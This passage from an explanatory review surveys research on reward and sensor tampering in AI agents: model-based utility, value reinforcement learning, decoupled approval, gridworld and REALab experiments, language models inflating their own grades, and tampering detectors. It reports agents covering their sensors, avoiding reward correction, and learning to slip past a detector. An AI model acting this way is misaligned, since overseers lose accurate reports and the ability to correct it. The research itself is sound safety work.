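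In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a hidden switch takes a random position once every four steps and otherwise stays put. The agent predicts the switch's next position and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. It can also overwrite its only view of the switch. If it keeps watching, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, so its average reward is 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it can only guess, and its average reward is 0.5.

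Had the designer defined success by the displayed position instead, the agent could display whatever it had guessed and always be right:

| What the guess has to match | Agent keeps watching | Agent overwrites its view |
|---|---|---|
| The position displayed to the agent | 0.875 | 1 |
| The position in the agent's model of the world | 0.875 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the agent protects its view because it needs fresh information. That reason disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. Hibbard acknowledges this, and that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

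The method mainly assumes that the designer can say what to look for before the agent has learned its model. The utility function might refer to "the height of the block", and a program must find whatever in the learned model corresponds to it. If nothing matches, or several things do, the method fails. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, expects future systems to learn models too complex for people to understand. That would make the matching harder as the agent becomes more capable of tampering.

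### Treating the reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to spare the designer from writing a utility function. Their agent assumes that some true utility function exists, and uses the rewards it receives as evidence of what that function is. It keeps two sets of beliefs. B describes what will happen, including the reward r that the sensor will report in state s. C describes which utility function u is likely to be the true one, and therefore which rewards an honest sensor would report. To score an action a, the agent averages over the states it might reach, the rewards it might observe there and the utility functions those rewards would support:

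$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s)$$

This alone does not remove the agent's reason to rig the sensor, because the formula equals the expected reward. A rigged reading would still count as evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action only if, in every state it might lead to, the two sets of beliefs predict the same rewards:

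$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Under this constraint, the agent expects its evidence to leave its beliefs about the true utility function unchanged on average, although any particular reward may still change them. The reward then drops out of the formula:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

Their chess example has two candidate utility functions. The first, with a probability of 2/3, gives −1 for losing, and the second, with a probability of 1/3, gives 1 for losing. Both give 0 for a neutral position. Without the constraint, the agent's best action is to lose and fix the sensor's reading at 1. The agent would treat that reading as proof that losing is good, so it values the action at 1. The constraint rules out this action because B gives a reading of 1 a probability of 1, while C gives it a probability of only 1/3. Losing with an unaltered sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 ×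 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position, which is worth 0.

In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state with a rigged sensor, while the constrained agent could usually choose only states where the sensor was not rigged. Both agents could move directly to any state, so the experiment checks the mathematics but gives little evidence of how a robot would behave.

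The design requires B and C to agree wherever the sensor is accurate. To arrange this, the designer must identify some states where the sensor is certainly accurate and fit C to them. In the toy model, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of ten utility functions. Everitt and Hutter also assume that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them, and they prove their result only for a single action followed by a single reward. They leave open whether it extends to a sequence of actions.

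### Tracing the paths from action to reward

The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues analyses such designs with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can influence another. For an arm rewarded for images of a lifted block, two of the paths are

$$\text{action} \to \text{block} \to \text{image} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{lens} \to \text{image} \to \text{reward}$$

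The designer wants the agent to gain reward through the first path, but input tampering uses the second. If no path leads from the action through an item to the reward, the agent cannot gain reward by influencing that item. If such a path exists, the agent may have an incentive to influence the item, but does not necessarily have one.

If the agent can reach the reward program's code, there is a third path:

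$$\text{action} \to \text{reward program} \to \text{reward}$$

A design called current-reward-function optimisation removes the agent's incentive to tamper with its reward function. The agent judges every plan by the reward function it has now, so replacing that function later gains it nothing. However, the agent may still have an incentive to tamper with the function's input. If the current function gives a high score to a photograph of a lifted block, a plan to tape that photograph over the camera lens still gets a high score.

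This approach can also give an agent a reason to avoid having its reward function corrected. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a faulty reward function rewards the agent for collecting rocks instead of diamonds until it visits a user who corrects the function. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function would never change has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds.

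A second grid world illustrates input tampering. The agent sees only four squares and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view by visiting a certain square, and the fakes stay in view as it moves, like pictures taped to a lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies.

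A history-based reward program receives every past action and observation, not just the latest image. If some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the task, the program can reward the agent only while it follows that rule. In the grid world, it would reward the agent for stepping up once, pushing the diamond to the right and stopping. A suitable reward therefore exists, but a designer who could write it could more easily program the behaviour directly. A practical version would have to reward success by many routes and still detect tampering, such as the arm reaching for the lens just before the block appears to rise.

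**Rewards based on belief.** Following Hibbard, the reward program receives the agent's belief about the world, which its predictive model works out from past actions and observations. The path through the lens still exists, but the belief also takes account of the action that changed the lens. Suppose that the model gives a 10% chance that the block is in the air, and that an image of a lifted block appears 95% of the time when it is and 5% of the time when it isn't. With a clean lens, one such image raises the belief to

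$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 68\%$$

If the model accounts for the photograph covering the lens, it predicts the image with certainty whether or not the belief is true. The belief therefore stays at 10%, and the agent gets no extra reward from the photograph.

The reward program must read these beliefs correctly, or the agent can look for beliefs that the program misreads. Further training can also change how the model encodes beliefs. The same pair of numbers might mean "90% lifted" before an update and "10% lifted" afterwards, which would reverse the reward. An agent that anticipates this may have an incentive to prevent updates to its model. As with the reward function, the agent loses that incentive if it plans as if the model would stay the same.

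### A model that learns through the same camera

The obvious objection to model-based and belief-based rewards is that the model gets its information from sensors the agent can alter. In the example above, the photograph fails only because the model accounts for it. If the model wrongly treats the lens as clean and each image as independent evidence, three images of a lifted block raise its estimated probability of a lift from 10% to 99.9%, and the agent earns almost the full reward from the photograph.

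*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler failures first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair point about most errors, since they lower the agent's utility and give it a reason to correct them. But an error that makes a covered lens look like success raises the reward, so training or planning will lead the agent towards it, much as training on a learned scorer made wrong-drawer failures more common.

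Rhinehart and colleagues' certainty-seeking agents, which almost never looked at the particles, probably had models with a similar error.

A model can learn to distinguish the world from the agent's view of it if the agent sometimes alters the view and then restores it. In Hibbard's first example, the agent overwrites its view for a few steps, and when it stops, the world has usually continued its pattern. The model can account for this only by representing the world separately from the view. The fake diamonds in the grid world can be removed to produce a similar effect, since adding a fifth one clears the view. Training a model to predict later images therefore encourages it to keep track of the real diamonds.

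A model trained only to predict images has no reason to keep track of permanent tampering. If a photograph stays on the lens forever, the model can predict every later image without keeping any record that the lens is blocked. A designer could cover and uncover the cameras during training so the model learns what each kind of obstruction does, but this would not help with obstructions the designer didn't think of.

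### Why every remedy needs an assumption

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that if any reward may be false, every policy can fall badly short, which explains why these designs all come with conditions. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world with the same observed rewards, in which each true reward r, between 0 and 1, becomes 1 − r.

The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the first, it collects t − G in the second. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals possible in the first world. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the two shortfalls are

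$$M - G \qquad \text{and} \qquad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$$

A policy's shortfalls in the two worlds always add up to M − m, where M and m are the highest and lowest possible totals. This is the worst policy's shortfall, and every policy falls short by at least half of it in one of the worlds. For example, if the possible totals over 100 steps range from 10 to 90, a policy that earns 60 falls short by 30 in one world and by 50 in the other. The two shortfalls add up to 80 for any policy, so no policy can keep both below 40.

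Assuming that most rewards are accurate does not necessarily help. The same paper describes worlds in which at most two states give false rewards, high rewards are common, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. With 100 states whose rewards might be false, the average shortfall can reach 0.99 per step, whether the agent treats reward as evidence or simply maximises it. After exploring, an agent that treats reward as evidence settles in the state whose reward seems most promising, and it cannot tell from its observations that this reward is false. Value reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that its designer can identify some states with accurate rewards and that false rewards come only from the agent's own interference.

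The agent can escape if it receives feedback about states other than the one it is in. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns about the reward for standing in the shower only while standing there, so nothing ever contradicts the false reading. With "decoupled" feedback, it might ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent able to move freely between states can learn the true reward of every state if each one meets either of two conditions:

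- The agent can get a report about it from a place that is known to be honest, such as the laboratory.
- The agent can get reports about it from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that could give false reports.

If up to 10 places may give false reports, reports from 21 places are enough, because at least 11 must be correct and a majority vote will give the right answer. Decoupled approval, a later training method, builds on the same idea.

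The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives a report and not on which state the report describes. Camera footage can easily break this assumption. If the arm tapes a photograph over its lens and 21 people in different places review the recording, they all see the same false picture. Their votes are useful only if some of them have another source, such as a motion-capture system or a view of the room.

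When no such feedback is available, the 2017 paper suggests making the agent less selective. A quantilising agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, so it is unlikely to pick one of the rare states with a false reward. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards, the average shortfall is at most about 0.06. But this figure also assumes that high rewards are common. In a lifting task, where almost every state earns zero, a state in which the camera is blocked could easily be among the few with a high observed reward.

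### Whether a trained agent would seek reward at all

These arguments assume an agent that chooses actions for the reward they will bring. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in how its reward is produced. An arm, for example, might attribute its reward either to lifting the block or to the image that reaches the reward program. Both explanations fit every attempt made without tampering equally well, so ordinary training can't refute the second. Taping a photograph over the lens would test which is right, and the earlier calculation suggests that such a test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it very unlikely to succeed.

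Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid this, including quantilisation, short planning horizons, imitating people and risk aversion, but they have concerns about each. In an article for The Decoder, they conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, also from 2022, rejects the starting assumption. In most deep reinforcement learning, the training program uses the reward to adjust the network's weights. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. Training an arm on lifted blocks strengthens whatever computations led to lifting, so the arm may end up pursuing lifted blocks rather than the reward itself. If it has never taped a photograph over the lens, training has never strengthened that behaviour. An agent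 that understood its own training might avoid tampering, because the resulting rewards would change its goals.

The two sides disagree less than the title of Turner's essay suggests. The essay includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of its reward button anyway, to prevent unwanted changes to its values. Pope calls this seeking power rather than reward, but either motive would give the AI a reason to alter its sensors.

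How far each argument applies depends on the kind of agent. Cohen and colleagues' assumption describes a program like Plan2Explore fairly well, because the program searches for actions with the highest predicted reward. Turner's account better fits a policy trained by trial and error, which need not work that way. Such a policy can still learn to tamper if it happens upon the behaviour while exploring, as the gripper that waved in front of the camera did. Everitt and colleagues point out that tabular Q-learning, a simple method that stores a value for each action in each state, converges on the reward-maximising policy in the limit. Turner's argument relies on training that stops well short of that limit, as it does for any robot in a large world.

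A popular analogy for Turner's side is that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their overriding aim. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether the analogy is strong enough to dismiss the danger. Experiments on rats illustrate the other possibility. Everitt and colleagues recount in the 2021 paper that rats that could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through an electrode kept pressing the button and forgot to eat and sleep. But the rats had already experienced the stimulation, so they resemble an agent that has discovered tampering by accident. An experiment to distinguish between the two views would need an agent that has never tampered, understands that it could, and has a clear opportunity.

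## Testing tamper-resistant designs on agents that can tamper

To study tampering, researchers need both a world where the agent can corrupt its reward input and a held-out measure that the agent can't reach. Simulators provide both, because the program stores the true state of the world. Most of the evidence so far therefore comes from small simulated worlds, and some comes from language models that grade their own work.

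### A bucket over the agent's head

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small worlds laid out as grids of squares. In each, the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers wanted.

In one of these worlds, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The visible reward depends on how many plants look watered, while the hidden score depends on how many are watered. If the agent steps on the square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, although nothing in the garden has changed.

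Honest work can't match this. If the agent returns to each plant every 20 steps, the share of the time that a plant is watered averages

$$\frac{1}{20} \sum_{k=0}^{19} 0.97^k = \frac{1 - 0.97^{20}}{20 \times 0.03} \approx 0.76$$

so about a quarter of the plants look dry at any moment. Under the bucket, none do.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both earned a high visible reward and a poor hidden score because they learned to alter their view instead of watering. The failure was expected, since neither algorithm has any defence against tampering, but it confirms that ordinary trial and error can find a way to tamper when one is a few steps away.

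Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the test is unfair, since the agent can't know that the bucket isn't a clever sprinkler system. They reply that designers will make such mistakes in practice, and that some designs can cope by using other information, such as decoupled feedback. A design that passes only because someone tuned it on the hidden score wouldn't count as progress.

### Language models in the same garden

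Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these worlds into text and tested four language models from 2025 without further training. At each step, a model received the grid as rows of characters, its recent observations and actions, and the four possible moves. These are the average scores in the tomato garden:

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
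| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao say the large gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But the prompts mentioned neither a goal nor a reward, so a model that walked into the bucket may just have been investigating an unfamiliar symbol. In another test world, a Qwen model walked onto a tile that can shut the agent down because it mistook the tile for something to collect. Qwen3-235B-Instruct kept few plants watered, but its two scores were identical in every set of runs, which suggests that it never used the bucket.

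Stating a goal can greatly change a model's score. In a boat-racing world, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. The garden results include no such comparison, so they show that language models end up with a false view, but not that they seek one for the reward.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the visible reward in four other worlds. In one, taking a shortcut lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score. Before training, the models scored close to the minimum on both measures. After training, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Prompts that encouraged exploration and a finer method of assigning credit to single steps didn't stop smaller models from settling on the shortcut. Training on a faulty reward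 can therefore open a gap between visible reward and hidden score in language-model agents too, but the agent in this world sees everything accurately. Nobody trained the models in the tomato garden, where the agent's view is false.

### A tile that overwrites the reward

The agents in the original garden found the bucket by trial and error. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with demonstrations that run in a web browser, shows an agent that arrives at tampering by planning instead. The agent is a scaled-down version of AIXI, an idealised reward-seeker much like the one Ring and Orseau gave a delusion box.

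The agent normally searches a maze for a square that dispenses reward. In the tampering demonstration, the maze also contains a tile that replaces every later reward with about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until the tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile. After that, every action earns the maximum reward, so the agent has no reason to do anything useful.

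The agent heads for the tile before it has ever touched it, so its model must already include what the tile does. Cohen and colleagues predict this behaviour for advanced planners, but here the designer built in both the search for reward and the knowledge of how to overwrite it. The thesis reports no held-out score, so the result illustrates the argument but is not a measurement. It also shows a weakness of short planning horizons, one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss. A six-step horizon only delayed the tampering until the agent's ordinary search brought it close to the tile.

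### Rewards that the agent can push around

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a DeepMind test platform with no secure reward channel. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world and receives feedback only through physical objects called registers, which it can push, carry or throw.

A typical register consists of a base block and an offset block, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. For example, if the base block is at 0 and the agent has earned a reward of 1, the program places the offset block at 1, and the agent reads 1 − 0 = 1.

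If the agent pushes the offset block to 6, it reads 6, but the program corrects this the next time it writes a reward. If the agent instead drags the base block to −20, the program still measures from that block's original position and places the offset block at 1. The agent then reads 1 − (−20) = 21, and every later reward will also be 20 too high.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The true value of the apples is the held-out measure.

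The platform also records the difference between each value the program writes and the value the agent reads. This helps distinguish an agent that tampers from one that hasn't learned the task, since both collect few apples. But researchers can't tell from this difference whether the agent moved a block for the reward or bumped into it on the way to an apple, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each design with a baseline agent.

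### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

The same group used this platform to test a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). The remedy replaces reward with approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action is in the current state. The score already accounts for later consequences, so the agent only has to maximise it one step at a time.

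At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. The program then adjusts the policy's parameters θ using only the action the agent asked about:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \tilde{d} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here α is the step size and $\tilde{d}$ is the approval the agent reads, which may be corrupt.

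For example, suppose an arm can either lift a block or press a button that adds 10 to the next score. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for lifting and 0 for pressing, and the policy currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action taken | Action asked about | Score the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | Lift | 1 |
| Lift | Press | 0 |
| Press | Lift | 11 |
| Press | Press | 10 |

An ordinary agent always receives feedback on the action it takes, so it encounters only the first and last rows, where pressing scores 9 more than lifting. With independent draws, all four rows are equally likely, and the average score is 6 for questions about lifting and 5 for questions about pressing. Pressing raises both averages by 5, so lifting leads by 1, as it would without the button.

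The same cancellation holds for any number of actions. If δ(k) is the true approval and c is the amount that the action taken adds to the score, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(k) + c)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\right] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)\right]$$

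The corruption is a separate term because the agent draws a and k independently. The last factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the corruption doesn't systematically push the policy towards pressing. It does make single updates noisier, because a score of 10 or 11 moves the policy much further than a score of 0 or 1.

### The conditions, and what a camera does to them

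The proof assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate and that the corruption adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Any such proof has to restrict the corruption somehow, because the earlier theorem shows that no policy can do well in every world where rewards may be false.

Uesato and colleagues consider the first assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise scores only on questions about those same actions. Suppose pressing the button adds 10 to questions about pressing and nothing to questions about lifting. If the agent presses on a fraction p of its steps, questions about pressing average 10p and questions about lifting average 1. At p = 0.5, pressing leads 5 to 1. Below p = 0.1, lifting leads and training makes pressing rarer. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method could still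 avoid tampering when such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

Both assumptions are hard to meet when the reward comes from a camera. The program calculates an ordinary sensory reward from the next image, which exists only for the action the agent took. To score a different action, the designer would need a person or model that can judge a proposed movement from the present image. Taping a photograph of a lifted block over the lens also would not add the same amount to every score. If the real block were still on the floor, a supervisor who relied on that image might wrongly approve of holding still and disapprove of reaching for the block.

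### How the designs did on the platform

The table gives results for the apple task. An episode counts as tampering if the difference between the written and read values exceeds 10 at any point. The policy-gradient agents use the update above, while the Q-learning agents estimate a value for each action.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
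| Ordinary reward learning through registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure reward gains nothing by moving a register, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate and lost little of the return.

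Most of the improvement over ordinary reward learning, however, came from maximising approval one step at a time, even without decoupling. An agent trained this way has no reason to travel to a distant register. It collected apples until its route passed a register, then picked the register up because that raised the next reading. Decoupling reduced tampering by a further 12 to 14 percentage points. Each figure averages only two training runs, but tampering rates varied by less than 3 points between runs for every agent except the ordinary reward learner, so this difference is probably real.

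The approval scores came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so the agents had a skilled supervisor that judged every action instantly. A designer who has such a supervisor for a robot can get much of the benefit by training the robot to copy the supervisor's choices, and agents trained by imitation with secure feedback scored 14.0. The experiment is good evidence about the incentive to tamper, but it doesn't show that people could supply enough accurate approval to train a robot.

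### When the corrupted channel is a grade

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested a much simpler kind of corruption. The channel is a grade that a language model gives its own answer rather than a camera, so the model can corrupt it just by writing a higher number.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained on arithmetic, judging the tone of film reviews, and summarising news. In the "Control" condition, the reward was an external score. In "Honest", the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In "Selfgrade", the model's own grade was the reward.

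Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 under Selfgrade, while its external score was about 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. The average grade for summaries exceeded the external score by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so the models overrated their summaries even when the grade didn't affect their reward. Part of the 0.55 gap may come from the external score, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary and can therefore underrate a good summary that uses different words. Linking the grade to the reward widened the gap by about 0.37.

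Agents sometimes did the task even while tampering. Under Selfgrade, Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right. The model writes the answer and the grade separately, so it can give a false grade without getting the answer wrong. By contrast, a robot that covers its camera lens with its gripper usually can't lift a block at the same time.

Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is always the better choice if it is available in every state and earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r < 1. The agent then gives up at least 1 − r in reward with each honest step, whatever the discount factor. A self-assigned grade fits these assumptions almost exactly. A robot with a camera fits them less well, because it must first find a movement that fools the camera, and that movement may work only from some positions.

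The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade does carry over to cameras. A designer could train one policy on a camera score and another on a separate measurement, and record the camera score for both. If the camera score greatly overstates success for the policy trained on it but only slightly for the other, rewarding the score is the likely cause. If it greatly overstates success for both, the scorer was inaccurate to begin with.

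### Telling real success from reported success

Another approach is to assume that agents will sometimes tamper and try to detect it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for developing tampering detectors. Each example includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and the detector must decide whether it really did.

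In one dataset, short computer programs either protect a diamond in a simulated vault or steal it. Three measurements check the vault's contents: how much the shiniest object shines, how hard the hardest object is, and whether a printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the thief takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate a diamond because a rock of equal hardness remains and the program has rewritten the functions that report shine and description.

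The detector trains on a trusted set of examples, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where they may be wrong and no labels show which ones are. Roger and colleagues have in mind an AI that first imitates people, whose actions the overseers understand, and later learns from reward, which may make its actions harder to interpret. For the arm and basket, the trusted set could be human demonstrations recorded with cameras that someone had checked.

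The benchmark's main score is an AUROC, the measure introduced with Robometer, calculated only over real and false successes. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. In the untrusted part of the vault's training data, 40% of examples are real successes and 10% are false successes. The other half have at least one negative measurement, and in almost all of them the diamond is gone. A detector that just repeats the measurements is therefore right about 90% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because it gives every real and false success the same rating. Robometer's accuracy on the drawer task was misleading for much the same reason.

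Roger and colleagues' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did not reach the maximum performance. The datasets are also fixed, so they can't be used to test what happens when an agent trains against the detector.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering with registers and tested it on an agent it hadn't trained on, where it detected every episode with tampering. They then used the network during training, reducing the agent's reward in proportion to the predicted probability of tampering and ending the episode if that probability exceeded 0.5.

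The agent eventually learned to get past the detector by turning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% for ordinary reward learning, and in 46% of episodes it did so without triggering the detector. Its true return was only 1.2. This trick appeared later in training than ordinary tampering, so a short experiment could have made the detector seem to work.

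Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent. If the detector isn't used in training, the agent gets no reward for evading it. But retraining rejected agents until one passes selects for agents that the detector misses.

### Whether the second sensor can fail too

A designer can judge any of these remedies by plotting the visible reward and the held-out measure throughout training. If the visible reward keeps rising after the held-out measure has levelled off or begun to fall, the reward has stopped tracking the task. On the apple task, the two would be far apart for the ordinary reward learner, which observed returns roughly 300 times those of the agent with a secure reward but had a true return of 1.0 instead of 14.8. CriticHack's check before training complements this plot but can't replace it.

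The plot is reliable only if the held-out measure is. In a simulator, the program can read the block's position directly, even when the arm hides the block from view. On a real robot, the held-out measure comes from another sensor, which may have the same weakness as the first. For example, a motion-capture system relies on cameras, so a gripper that closes around the block can hide the tracking markers.

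Suppose a robot tries to lift a block 1,100 times, failing 1,000 times and succeeding 100 times. Each of two cameras detects every success but also registers 100 of the failures as successes. If their errors are independent, both cameras are wrong in about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 of the failures.

Now suppose that one movement of the arm blocks both views and causes 80 of each camera's 100 mistakes. Each camera makes its other 20 mistakes independently among the remaining 920 failures. The expected number of failures that fool both cameras is

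$$80 + 920 \times \left(\frac{20}{920}\right)^2 \approx 80.4$$

The table also includes a scale under the basket, which registers a lift when the weight drops. The scale has the same error rate as a camera, but its errors are independent of the cameras' errors. An attempt counts as a success only if all the sensors register a lift.

| Sensors | Failures that pass as successes | Share of reported successes that are real |
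|---|---|---|
| One camera | 100 | 50% |
| Two cameras, independent mistakes | 10 | 91% |
| Two cameras, one movement blocks both | 80 | 55% |
| One camera and the scale | 10 | 91% |
| Both cameras, one movement blocks both, and the scale | 8 | 93% |

When one movement blocks both views, the second camera removes only about a fifth of the false successes. Training could make the result worse than it is in the table. If the reward requires both cameras to agree, blocking both views gets the same reward as a real lift, and an untrained arm may find it more easily than lifting.

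Before relying on a held-out sensor, a designer can move the arm through the positions that block the first camera and check the second sensor's readings. The arm could also distort the scale's reading by lifting one edge of the basket, but this would not hide the block from the cameras, so the designer might notice.
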